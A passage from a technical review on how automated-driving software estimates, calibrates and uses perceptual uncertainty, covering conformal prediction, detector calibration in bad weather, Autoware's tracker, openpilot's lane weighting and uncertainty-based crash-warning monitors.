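Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, proposed that safety requirements limit perceptual uncertainty separately for different driving situations. Four Bosch engineers (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) similarly warn in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that average performance on a test set is not enough for safety, partly because common situations dominate the average and partly because it gives a distant object the same weight as a near one.

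### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers, with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. In the usual version, split conformal prediction, engineers start with a trained network and a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples held out from training.

1. For each example, they compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the prediction fits the truth. For a pedestrian's position, it could be the error in metres.
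2. They choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding up.
3. For a new input $X$, the prediction set $C(X)$ contains every answer whose nonconformity score would be at most $\hat q$.

With 999 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold is the 900th smallest error. If that is 0.8 metres, the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around the estimated position. The guarantee is

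$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. The short proof in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) ranks the new example's error among the 999 old ones. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900, in which case the circle contains the true position.

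The proof assumes nothing about the network, so the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, as *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses. A bad network makes large errors on the calibration set, so its circle is too big to be useful.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, and the actual coverage depends on the one they did collect. With 1,000 examples, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers 1,000 sufficient for most purposes. With 100 examples, the range is roughly 84% to 95%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that coverage below the target matters most in safety-critical uses, where a single system has to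 perform well.

A 90% coverage guarantee is an average over inputs, so it can hold even when coverage at night is poor. If nine frames in ten come from the day, 95% coverage by day and 45% by night satisfy it. Engineers can set a separate threshold for each group of inputs, but each group then needs its own calibration examples.

Very small miss rates need very large calibration sets. The threshold's rank cannot be higher than $n$, so

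$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\le n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls a pair $(n,\alpha)$ that meets this condition feasible. For $\alpha$ = one in a million, $n$ has to be at least 999,999. With fewer examples, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every position on the map. With exactly 999,999, the threshold is the largest error in the calibration set, so one badly labelled frame could determine the size of the circle. Engineers can't collect enough independent examples by recording a few long drives, because consecutive frames are almost identical. The one-in-a-million limit also applies to each prediction, and a car that makes 30 predictions a second makes a million in about nine hours.

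### Conformal methods for changing conditions and moving objects

Driving data are seldom exchangeable, since rain can last for an hour and each frame resembles the one before. Several variants relax the assumption, but they have drawbacks.

*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that when each observation depends on earlier ones, coverage can still be at least $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a penalty for the dependence that is small if the dependence fades quickly. But the theory assumes that the data's overall statistics stay the same, so it does not help with a change such as the first snow of the year.

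Another variant gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble current conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) reviews a test on artificial data with sudden changes, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a target of 20%. But the formal bound depends on the distance between the old and new distributions, which nobody knows in practice, so the weights are chosen by rule of thumb.

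Adaptive methods adjust the threshold during operation, widening the prediction set after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success. Over a long period, the miss rate approaches the target even if conditions change, although misses may cluster just after a change. These methods require the software to learn soon after each prediction whether it was right. This is feasible for forecasts, because the car can often see where a person went two seconds later, but much harder for detection, because the car gets no report of the objects it failed to detect.

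Forecasts are more complicated because each one contains many points. If every point has a 90% range, the chance that the whole path stays within its ranges can be far below 90%. For ten points, the simplest safe correction is to require 99% at each, which makes the ranges wide. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead use a copula, a function that describes how errors at different times are related. A cyclist who is ahead of the forecast after one second will probably still be ahead after two, and accounting for this allows narrower ranges with the same overall coverage. They calibrate each type of scenario separately and measure errors along and across the lane.

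This assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with old ones from the same type of scenario, and that the software identifies the type correctly. The predictor outputs several possible paths, but the calibration uses only the error of the one that came closest to what happened. That path can be identified only afterwards, so the planner would have to stay clear of the ranges around all of them. Shu and colleagues suggest that roadside sensors could keep the calibration current by recording where road users went, but they have not tested this.

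### Calibration in fog, snow and darkness

All these repairs work best when the calibration examples resemble what the car will meet, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) surveyed 104 papers on guarantees for cyber-physical systems and found that researchers rarely state their assumptions about neural networks. One example they give is the assumption of "no distribution shift". When it fails, they write, a monitor based on conformal prediction no longer offers the intended safety.

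Abrecht and colleagues argue that a neural network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction and generalises as imperfectly as any other. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar settings, adds that scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the object's class and size, and that recalibrating is difficult without labelled examples from the new setting.

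Recent measurements are more mixed than these warnings suggest. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows three of the five. Accuracy here is mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes.

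| Detector | Accuracy, clear day | Accuracy, night | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

DETR shows the expected pattern, although poor training may explain some of its error. Its accuracy is low even on clear days, and Kuzucu and colleagues reduced a related detector's calibration error from 13.8 to 2.9 points by training it for longer on larger images. The night pictures also come from a different collection than the daytime ones, so lighting isn't the only difference between them. But accuracy hardly fell on fog pictures from the same collection as the night ones, which suggests that darkness was the main cause of the drop at night.

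YOLO11m's calibration error goes down at night, even though its accuracy halves and the share of people it finds drops from 55% to 36%. This is possible because the expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the boxes that a detector outputs, so the people it misses don't count. Large numbers of boxes with very low scores can also lower the ECE. If 10,000 boxes score 0.01 and 1% of them are correct, they are perfectly calibrated. Adding 200 boxes that score 0.9, of which only 60% are correct, raises the overall ECE to only 0.006.

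Taylor and colleagues measured the misses directly. They used conformal risk control, which applies the conformal idea to an average loss, here the fraction of objects in a picture that the detector misses. For $n$ calibration pictures with an average loss of $\hat R(\tau)$ at score threshold $\tau$, it picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

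They set $\alpha$ to 20% and calibrated the threshold on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects. Calibrating separately for night conditions brought the miss rate back to 20%, but the threshold had to be so low that each picture contained 43 to 117 false boxes. The car would also need to recognise the conditions, and they failed to identify fog from the camera picture alone.

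A second model was then trained to estimate the probability that each box is real. On ordinary driving pictures, its calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In fog, 17% of the boxes with a stated probability near 9% were real, so the stated probability was about half what it should have been. A rule that discards boxes below 10% would have discarded the boxes around those real objects.

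So poor calibration is a weak reason to ignore uncertainty in conditions where engineers have plenty of labelled data, because they can correct it with very little work. It is a much better reason not to rely on a fixed threshold in conditions they have not sampled, where a warning would also be most useful. Even there, a badly calibrated estimate could justify slowing down if it tends to rise when the network is wrong.

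### Objects without a box

If the detector outputs no box for a woman between two vans, it also outputs no uncertainty about her. The planner gets the same empty list as it would if nobody were there. Calibration cannot help here because it only adjusts the scores of boxes the detector outputs.

Such misses are common. In the weather tests by Taylor and colleagues, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box even when they kept every box scoring 0.001 or more, so changing the threshold could not lower the miss rate any further. They also report that another detector, trained on one driving dataset and tested on another, missed 58% of the objects, although 13% of its boxes were false.

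Many conformal methods for object detectors guarantee the position or class only of objects the detector found, not of objects it missed. Calibrating the score threshold against the miss rate does account for missed objects. Another approach enlarges the boxes until they cover the missed objects, but it fails on images where the detector drew no boxes. Taylor and colleagues describe a study of railway signals in which two of three detectors could not meet the target for this reason.

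Comparing several networks does not solve the problem if they all miss the same object. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, mostly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran five detectors on scenes with a stop sign and used the spread of the detectors' scores as a stand-in for uncertainty (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). Their procedure sets any score below 0.20 to zero, so if all five detectors miss the sign, the spread is zero, the same as for perfect agreement. The average score is also zero, which researchers can recognize as a failure because they know the sign is there, but a car on an unfamiliar road lacks that information.

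One reply is to describe space instead of objects. An occupancy grid, which roboticists have used since the 1980s, divides the ground into small cells and gives each a probability that something is in it. Each cell starts at 0.5. Suppose a laser beam is four times as likely to pass through an empty cell as through an occupied one. After one beam passes through a cell, its odds of occupancy fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 0.2, and a second beam lowers the probability to about 0.06. No beam reaches the ground behind the van, so those cells stay at 0.5, and the planner can distinguish them from cells that are probably empty. If a beam hits the woman's shoulder, her cell becomes probably occupied, whether or not the camera's detector recognises a pedestrian.

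But much of a city street is hidden at any moment, and a car that treated every unseen cell as occupied would hardly move. Some newer systems also use a neural network to predict the grid from camera pictures, which brings the calibration problem back. Even perfect calibration isn't enough. If the woman fills 10 cells of a 10,000-cell grid and the rest are empty, a network that gives every cell a 0.001 probability of being occupied is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't show where she is.

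Dense uncertainty maps apply the same idea to every pixel of an image. A segmentation network assigns class probabilities to each pixel, so a person it fails to label may still appear as a patch of uncertain pixels in the road. The planner would then have to decide how to respond to a patch with no class, speed or exact distance. The patch appears only if the network is unsure, and a network can be highly confident when it misclassifies a person as road, which Abrecht and colleagues give as an example of an especially dangerous error.

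A coarser option is to give the whole picture one uncertainty value. *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls for detectors that can flag a scene for human intervention when they cannot make reliable predictions. This could work for fog or an unfamiliar kind of street, where the entire picture looks unusual. The woman at dusk is a harder case, because a few dozen unclear pixels between two parked vans barely change the whole picture.

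## What deployed driving software does with uncertainty

It is hard to tell how often the software in commercial vehicles uses its networks' uncertainty estimates, because companies keep the source code secret.

### How well the gap is documented

Most published statements that vehicles ignore uncertainty come from researchers presenting ways to use it, so they have some reason to describe the problem as unsolved. Jiao, Liang and colleagues wrote in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) that, to the best of their knowledge, commercial driver-assistance systems did not consider perception uncertainty. *SUPER-AD* calls current end-to-end driving systems "fundamentally uncertainty-blind", but the systems it compares are research models.

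*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether driving software passes uncertainty to the planner. It warns that when each module discards uncertainty, the planner receives single values with no record of how reliable they were. It also describes modern architectures as carrying uncertainty through the whole pipeline, but its examples of this are estimation methods, not vehicles. Its account of particular companies relies on their own technical communications and regulatory filings, a limitation it acknowledges and attributes to the secrecy of production designs.

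Engineers could say what deployed driving software does with uncertainty, but the available studies asked them about other things. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019 survey of people who build autonomous systems. The most common answer about monitoring during operation was checking that variables stay within set ranges (29%), followed by monitoring requirements (21%). The most common response to a problem was to notify a human operator (30%). The closest the results come to a network's uncertainty is one write-in answer on handling errors, "probability of correctness". Only 34 people answered these questions. Across the whole survey, 40% of respondents worked on spacecraft and 9% on cars, and only 12% of the autonomous components used machine learning. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) is more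 relevant because it draws on group interviews in the Swedish car industry, but it covers data, annotation and relations between companies.

A car's behaviour does not show whether its software acts on uncertainty. A driverless car that slows down in fog may be following a fixed rule for low visibility, a driving style learned from people, or an uncertainty estimate. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests for help to remote staff, but a request alone does not show whether a network's uncertainty triggered it. Companies that do use uncertainty also have little to gain from publishing how. Anyone can therefore check publicly available code to see whether deployed software seldom acts on uncertainty, but for the rest of the industry that claim is an educated guess.

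### Autoware's switch for distrusting a probability

The object tracker in Autoware, which is open-source driving software, accepts detections from up to 12 channels, such as a lidar network, a radar, or a combination of camera and lidar. Its documentation, Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, lists five switches for each channel. One controls whether the channel may start new tracks. The other four control whether the tracker relies on the channel's object sizes, classes, orientations and existence probabilities. An existence probability is supposed to be the chance that a detected object is really there.

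The field's name is misleading for at least one detector, a network that finds objects in laser scans. According to the network's documentation, Autoware Foundation's *lidar centerpoint*, the field holds its classification confidence, "not probability".

In August 2025 a developer at the Japanese company TIER IV changed the tracker to stop it from losing objects. CodeScene (2026), an automated code review, reproduces part of this change. According to the developer's description, the change disables, among other things, trust in the existence probability for input channels. Previously, the code that updates a track replaced an untrusted probability with a fixed default. It now uses whatever value the detection carries, so if untrusted channels still get a fixed value, an earlier step has to supply it.

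In early 2026, Autoware's documentation still listed trust as the default. A particular vehicle may use a different setting, because anyone who installs Autoware can override the default by editing a configuration file.

The arithmetic of the update suggests why distrusting a score can keep objects from getting lost. The tracker stores a probability $r$ that a track is a real object. When a detection matches the track, the tracker combines $r$ with the detection's existence probability $e$, an assumed chance $t$ of a true detection and an assumed chance $f$ of a false one. If it does so by Bayes' rule, as these inputs suggest, the new value is

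$$r'=\frac{r\,e\,t}{r\,e\,t+(1-r)\,f}$$

For example, with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, a matching detection with a score of 0.9 raises a track from 0.5 to 0.80, but one with a score of 0.2 lowers it to 0.47, although the detector has just found the object again. The tracker would gradually lose a distant pedestrian who scored 0.2 in every frame, even while the detector kept finding her. If the tracker used a fixed value such as 0.8 in place of the score, every detection would strengthen her track.

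The same change made a track's existence probability fall more slowly between detections, halving every 0.5 seconds instead of every 0.3. An object hidden behind a van for one second now keeps 25% of its probability, up from 10%. Losing track information can be dangerous. Before Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the software dropped a pedestrian's history each time it changed her label.

But if every detection gets the same value, a puff of steam that scored 0.3 supports its track as strongly as a bus that scored 0.95. False tracks may then last longer and cause needless braking. The developer apparently accepted that risk to lose fewer real objects. This is only one change to one project, but it is unusually direct evidence of why engineers discard an estimate. The score required no extra computation, but it was not a probability, and treating it as one could make the tracker worse.

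Other defaults limit the role of uncertainty. The tracker does not publish tentative, lower-confidence tracks, so later modules never receive them. It leaves out uncertainty about the car's own motion unless someone turns that option on. Its diagnostics issue a warning if data arrive half a second late and an error after a full second, but the documentation lists no threshold for uncertainty, so a covariance could grow very large without triggering either alert.

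A trust switch also has to work everywhere it applies. In a draft fix, *fix(autoware_multi_object_tracker): tracker update path, shape gating, and association data structure*, the same developer, technolojin (2026), reported that the tracker was still using size measurements that a channel had marked as untrusted, and that its estimates of vehicle length gradually shrank as a result.

### What a discarded variance does to a tracker

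Position variances are as easy to discard as scores, because a tracker runs without them. Autoware's tracker is an extended Kalman filter, a version of the standard method for combining a prediction with a measurement. For a single distance, the basic filter works like this. The track predicts a distance $x$ with variance $P$, and the detector measures $z$ with variance $R$. The filter computes a gain $K$ between 0 and 1 and uses it to set the new estimate $\hat x$ and its variance $P'$:

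$$K=\frac{P}{P+R},\qquad \hat x=x+K(z-x),\qquad P'=(1-K)P$$

The closer the gain is to 1, the more the estimate follows the measurement instead of the prediction. If the detector supplies no variance, engineers have to choose a fixed $R$ in advance.

Suppose the track predicts that a pedestrian is 20 metres away, with a variance of 1 m², and the detector now places her at 22 metres. Engineers set $R$ to 0.25 m² after tests in clear weather, but in today's fog the true variance is 4 m². The fixed $R$ gives a gain $K$ of 0.8, so the actual variance of the filter's error is $(1-K)^2P+K^2R_{\text{true}}=0.04\times1+0.64\times4=2.6$ m².

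| | With the fixed variance (0.25 m²) | With the true variance (4 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimated distance | 21.6 m | 20.4 m |
| Error the filter reports (standard deviation) | 0.45 m | 0.89 m |
| Actual error (standard deviation) | 1.61 m | 0.89 m |

The filter's estimate would have been more accurate without the detection, since the prediction alone had a standard deviation of only 1 metre. The standard deviation the filter reports is also less than a third of its real error. A planner that requires 95% certainty about the pedestrian's distance would allow 1.96 reported standard deviations, or 0.88 metres, on each side. Her true distance falls within that range only about 41% of the time.

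The understated error can also make the tracker lose track of the pedestrian. To decide whether a new detection belongs to an existing track, a tracker uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between them in standard deviations. Suppose the pedestrian stands still and the tracker accepts detections up to three standard deviations from her estimated position. With the fixed variance, this limit is $3\sqrt{0.2+0.25}$, or 2 metres. The real gap between estimate and detection has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2.6+4}$, about 2.6 metres, so the tracker rejects about 43% of the correct detections. The August 2025 change to Autoware addresses this kind of problem too. According to its description, as reproduced by CodeScene, the change includes minimum covariance values to prevent large Mahalanobis distances.

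Engineers could be cautious and set $R$ to 4 m² permanently. In clear weather, with a true variance of 0.25 m², the tracker's actual error would then be 0.81 metres, slightly below the 0.89 metres it reports, but an accurate setting would reduce the error to 0.45 metres. The higher setting would also make the tracker slow to respond. If the car ahead braked and was suddenly 2 metres closer than predicted, the first update would register only 0.4 metres of that change.

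The alternative is to have the detector supply a new variance with each detection. *Uncertainty Quantification for Adaptive Measurement Noise in Kalman Filter Based Object Tracking* (Ulreich, Kaup and Ebert, 2024) proposes a way to do this for 3D object detection. But this helps only if the detector's variance rises in fog. If the detector outputs 0.25 m² in all weather, the tracker does no better than it would with a fixed variance of 0.25 m².

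### Openpilot's weighted lane lines

In openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma, a neural network's confidence has directly affected the steering. *WIP* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the version current at the time. For each lane line, the network produced 192 points, each with a mean and a standard deviation, and a confidence score for the whole line. It also predicted a path for the car to follow. The planner computed the desired path by averaging the left line, the right line and the predicted path, weighted by the confidence scores.

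As a simplified example, suppose the lane lines imply that the car should stay where it is, while the predicted path runs 0.6 metres to the left. If the lines get a weight of 0.9, the car aims 0.06 metres to the left. If their weight falls to 0.3, it aims 0.42 metres to the left. This product used confidence after perception, so Jiao and colleagues' statement that commercial systems do not consider uncertainty should be read narrowly. However, the weights only determined how closely the car followed each output. Neither paper describes the original software slowing down because of low confidence.

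Liang and colleagues tested the design in a simulator with a "dirty road patch", a pattern that looks like ordinary dirt to a driver but misleads the network. The confidence scores dropped at about 30 metres along the road, before the car reached the patch at 40 metres and before it started to drift, so they gave a useful warning. The planner responded by relying more on the predicted path, but that path also bent to the left because it came from the same network and the same image. The car ended up more than a metre off course, enough to enter the opposite lane.

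A planner that switches away from an uncertain output needs something better to switch to. Here the alternative was another output with the same weakness, and the average included no confidence score for it. The response to uncertainty did not include slowing down.

Comma has since reduced the role of the lane lines. Version 0.8.3, from 2021, added a mode that steers only by a path from a network trained end to end and uses no lane-line weights. Openpilot changes often, so the weighted average shows only what a product on sale did in 2021.

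### Why modules pass on so little

Direct evidence about engineers' reasons is scarce, so the explanations are partly inference from how the software fits together.

A threshold simplifies later steps. The detector may output hundreds of doubtful boxes, and the threshold reduces them to a short list that the planner can treat as real objects. It also keeps changes in the network from affecting the planner. If retraining moves a pedestrian's typical score from 0.6 to 0.8, the perception team can adjust one threshold. If braking force depended on the raw score, the car would brake differently after every retraining, and the planning team would have to retest everything.

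Message formats, which define the data that one module sends to another, are a weaker explanation, at least in Autoware. Its format already includes a probability for each object class and a confidence for each traffic light. Autoware Foundation's *Changelog for package autoware_perception_msgs* (2026) records that in April 2026 its developers added comments stating that both range from 0 to 1. But there is no agreement about what the values mean within that range, so someone writing a planner cannot tell whether objects marked 0.8 are real 80% of the time.

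However, some kinds of uncertainty do not fit in such messages. If a detector cannot determine whether a pedestrian is 20 or 35 metres away, a message with one position and one covariance has to place the pedestrian roughly 27.5 metres away, give or take 7.5. The message then treats 27.5 metres as the most likely distance, although the pedestrian is almost certainly not there. Sending both possibilities would require a different format and a planner that can handle alternatives.

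Different teams, and sometimes different companies, build perception and planning. *Automotive Perception Software Development* investigates relations between companies as one of several challenges, though not in connection with uncertainty. A carmaker can write a required accuracy into a contract and check it on a test set. Requiring a supplier's confidence scores to stay calibrated in all weather is harder, because someone would need labelled data from every kind of weather to check them. When a planner brakes for a detection with a confidence score of 0.3, it may also be unclear which company has to fix the problem.

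Benchmarks give the perception team little reason to make its confidence scores match how often its detections are correct. Average precision, the usual measure for detectors, depends only on the order of the scores. If one detector gives three boxes scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives the same boxes 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, both get the same average precision. A team could therefore win a competition with scores that are useless as probabilities.

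Czarnecki and Salay point out that measurement engineers have largely abandoned the concept of accuracy and estimate uncertainty instead, and they argue that perception is also a kind of measurement. By that standard, a detector that outputs a distance should also output an error range. But a planning team would still need to know whether using that range prevents collisions. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, there is no widely adopted test of whether an uncertainty estimate is calibrated with respect to collision risk. Chen and colleagues add that earlier perception research does not explicitly address whether an uncertainty matters to the car's plan.

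### Measured gains from passing uncertainty on

Jiao and colleagues modified openpilot to see what its planner could do with better uncertainty estimates. The original network drives while confidence is high. When the combined confidence in the lane lines falls below a threshold, a second network takes over. It uses a variance head to estimate noise in the data and dropout to estimate uncertainty about what the network has not learned. This design also limits computation, because the repeated dropout runs are needed only after confidence has dropped.

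The second network gives each point on a lane line a mean $\mu$ and a total standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner moves the left line's points to $\mu-\sigma$ and the right line's to $\mu+\sigma$. Positions further to the left have higher values, so this moves both lines inwards and narrows the lane the planner uses. The planner then gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. If the left line's standard deviations add up to three times the right line's, the left line gets a weight of 0.25 and the right one 0.75. The controller restricts the steering and lowers the speed to match.

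In tests with the dirty road patch, the car drifted 55% to 90% less than with the original software. A drift of 1 metre would shrink to between 0.1 and 0.45 metres. Liang and colleagues put the threshold for leaving a highway lane at 0.735 metres, so a reduction of this size could keep the car in its lane.

The result is promising but narrow. The patch was designed to cause errors in the original network, so the figures may not hold for ordinary fog or faded paint. Jiao and colleagues also changed several things at once, including the network, weights, steering limits and speed. A simpler rule that slowed the car whenever confidence dropped might have produced part of the gain without using variances.

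The evidence from modular research systems is weaker. In the simulated drives by Shah and colleagues, the predictor had no class probabilities to pass on. Chen and colleagues got their gain by selecting the uncertainties that affected the plan. *SUPER-AD* mentions an earlier study in which forecasts of other road users were more robust when the predictor accounted for uncertainty in the map, but it doesn't give the size of the gain.

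### End-to-end networks

End-to-end training removes some of the hand-overs where modular software discards uncertainty. A single network could, in principle, keep weak evidence of a pedestrian in its internal features until it chooses a path. It could also learn to drive cautiously without computing an uncertainty estimate. If the drivers in its training videos slow down in fog, a network that imitates them will probably slow down too.

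*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) offers some support for learned caution. The study used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train a driving agent with deliberately unreliable perception. It compared agents with and without a signal of how unreliable perception was at that moment. The agents typically responded to unreliable perception by driving defensively. The signal imitated an ideal uncertainty estimate, so the tests don't show how useful a real network's estimate would be.

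Learning from human drivers has a weakness that this experiment does not. People slow down when they cannot see well, but a camera and a network fail in other situations too. A driver at dusk may see the woman between the vans clearly and pass her at normal speed, while the camera records only a few dark pixels. A network trained on this drive learns that a few dark pixels are no reason to slow down. It has no example of how a person would drive if they could see only what the camera records.

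*SUPER-AD* adds an explicit uncertainty estimate to a camera-only, end-to-end driving system. The system turns camera images into a map of the ground seen from above. For each pixel, it predicts a raw score and a standard deviation for every class, draws random samples from these distributions, applies the softmax to each sample and averages the results. Adding up the averages for the drivable classes gives the probability $\bar p$ that the pixel is drivable. Noise in the scores pulls $\bar p$ towards the middle. With two classes and a difference of 2 between their scores, $\bar p$ is 0.88 without noise, but about 0.72 if the difference has a standard deviation of 3.

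The system then computes the entropy $H$ of $\bar p$, which is 0 for certainty and 1 for an even split, and gives the pixel a safety score:

$$S=\bar p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H$$

The two probabilities in the example become safety scores of 0.68 and 0.53. The planner proposes several paths, discards any that cross non-drivable pixels, and weights the rest by the lowest safety score along each. Since $S$ always rises with $\bar p$, the entropy term never changes which of two paths has the higher minimum score. It changes only how much weight the map gets relative to the planner's own preferences. But the noise that the averaging builds into $\bar p$ can reorder the paths.

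The tests used difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

| Version of the system | Score on difficult scenes |
|---|---|
| Without a map of drivable areas | 59.70 |
| With uncertainty about road boundaries drawn as lines | 59.02 |
| With a map of drivable areas, but no uncertainty | 66.55 |
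| With the map and its uncertainty | 69.19 |
| With a lane-following rule as well | 69.74 |
| Human driver | 89.74 |

The map of drivable areas accounts for most of the improvement, almost 7 points. Adding uncertainty to the map gains another 2.6 points, but adding uncertainty about boundary lines gains nothing. The benchmark is also non-reactive, meaning other road users do not respond to the car's choices, so the scores are weak evidence of how people behind an automated car would cope if it became hesitant.

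Larger models that combine vision, language and driving may make uncertainty even harder to find. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* concludes that, on current evidence, they hide measurement uncertainty inside a single learned policy instead of providing it in a form usable in a safety argument. Such a policy may contain no separate number that an engineer could inspect and decide to distrust, as they can with Autoware's existence probability.

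Explicit maps like the one in *SUPER-AD* keep an uncertainty value available, but it covers only aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. The paper opens with an example of a planner that steered off the road because the network had high confidence that the ground there was drivable. Image noise is only one possible cause of such an error. If the network has never learned what a flooded verge looks like, the map may show it as safe road with very little uncertainty.

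## Whether high uncertainty predicts failure

A monitor that slows the car whenever a network is unsure relies on a chain of assumptions:

1. High uncertainty means that the network's output is probably wrong.
2. A wrong output means that the car is about to behave dangerously.
3. The warning comes early enough for the car to avoid the danger.

A monitor that raises an alarm when a neural network is uncertain assumes that the network is likely to be wrong, that the error would affect the car's path, and that the alarm will come early enough to act on. Each assumption can fail. At dusk, a detector may hesitate between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" for a woman standing between two vans, yet still locate her correctly. It may misjudge the length of a van in a side street, which doesn't affect the car's path. Or it may become uncertain only when the woman is two metres from the bumper. Even if all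 three assumptions hold, the monitor raises no alarm when the network is confidently wrong, such as when it mistakes a flooded verge for road.

### Measuring a warning

Researchers test a monitor by comparing its alarms with what happened next. Suppose a test contains 100 moments shortly before a crash and 900 ordinary moments. The monitor raises an alarm at 80 of the pre-crash moments and 90 of the ordinary ones. Its true positive rate, also called recall, is 80%, and its false positive rate is 10%. Its precision, the share of alarms that precede a crash, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. Precision depends on how common crashes are in the test, so this figure does not apply to ordinary roads.

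These figures all change with the alarm threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pre-crash moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which is 0.5 if the scores are random. If two pre-crash moments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary ones score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the pre-crash moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

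Warning time is the interval between the first alarm and the failure. How much a car needs depends mostly on its speed. At 14 metres a second (50 km/h), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay stops in about 19 metres, so the alarm must come at least 1.4 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. At 30 metres a second, the car needs 81 metres to stop and 2.7 seconds of warning.

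### The first crash predictions

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, trained a network to steer a car at about 15 mph in Udacity's driving simulator. The network chose one of 200 steering angles for each camera image. They ran it 128 times per image with dropout and calculated several measures of uncertainty. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, worked best. At their chosen threshold, it flagged 73% of the moments three seconds before a crash, but also 28% of ordinary moments. The simulator sent six images a second, so this produced more than one false alarm a second on average.

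The paper also reports that uncertainty first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before each of the first five crashes. Because false alarms were frequent, some of those crossings may have happened by chance.

A year later, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) used a steering network's uncertainty to decide when a car should brake, in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. In the CARLA simulator, they placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. They sampled many versions of the network and measured what share of them agreed closely with the chosen steering angle. The car slowed down when agreement fell below 70%, and braked and asked the driver to take over when it fell below 60%. In unfamiliar conditions, this raised the estimated probability of a safe run from 0 to 0.90. In the situation the network had trained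 on, the car stayed safe and never stopped to request a takeover.

That is what a monitor should do, but the test was easy because the researchers had first watched the car drive without the rule, seen uncertainty spike as the car approached the obstacle, and designed the thresholds to catch that spike.

### Predicting when a simulated car leaves the track

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a much larger test, again in the Udacity simulator. They trained copies of DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns one camera image into a steering angle. The training set was more than 32,000 images from sunny laps, so sunny weather counted as normal.

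The test used recordings of simulated drives with 265 failures, most of them points where the car left the track. The drives included 21 laps in extreme conditions such as snow at night, 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow, and sunny laps driven by "mutants", which are networks with deliberately planted faults.

For each image, Grewal and colleagues calculated the variance of the steering angle across dropout runs or ensemble members, and kept the highest value in each short time window. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the values from normal laps. They used this curve to set a threshold that normal driving should exceed in only a chosen share of windows, from 5% down to 0.001%. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of failure. With one-second windows, a share of 1% means a false alarm about every 100 seconds of normal driving, and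 0.1% means one about every 17 minutes.

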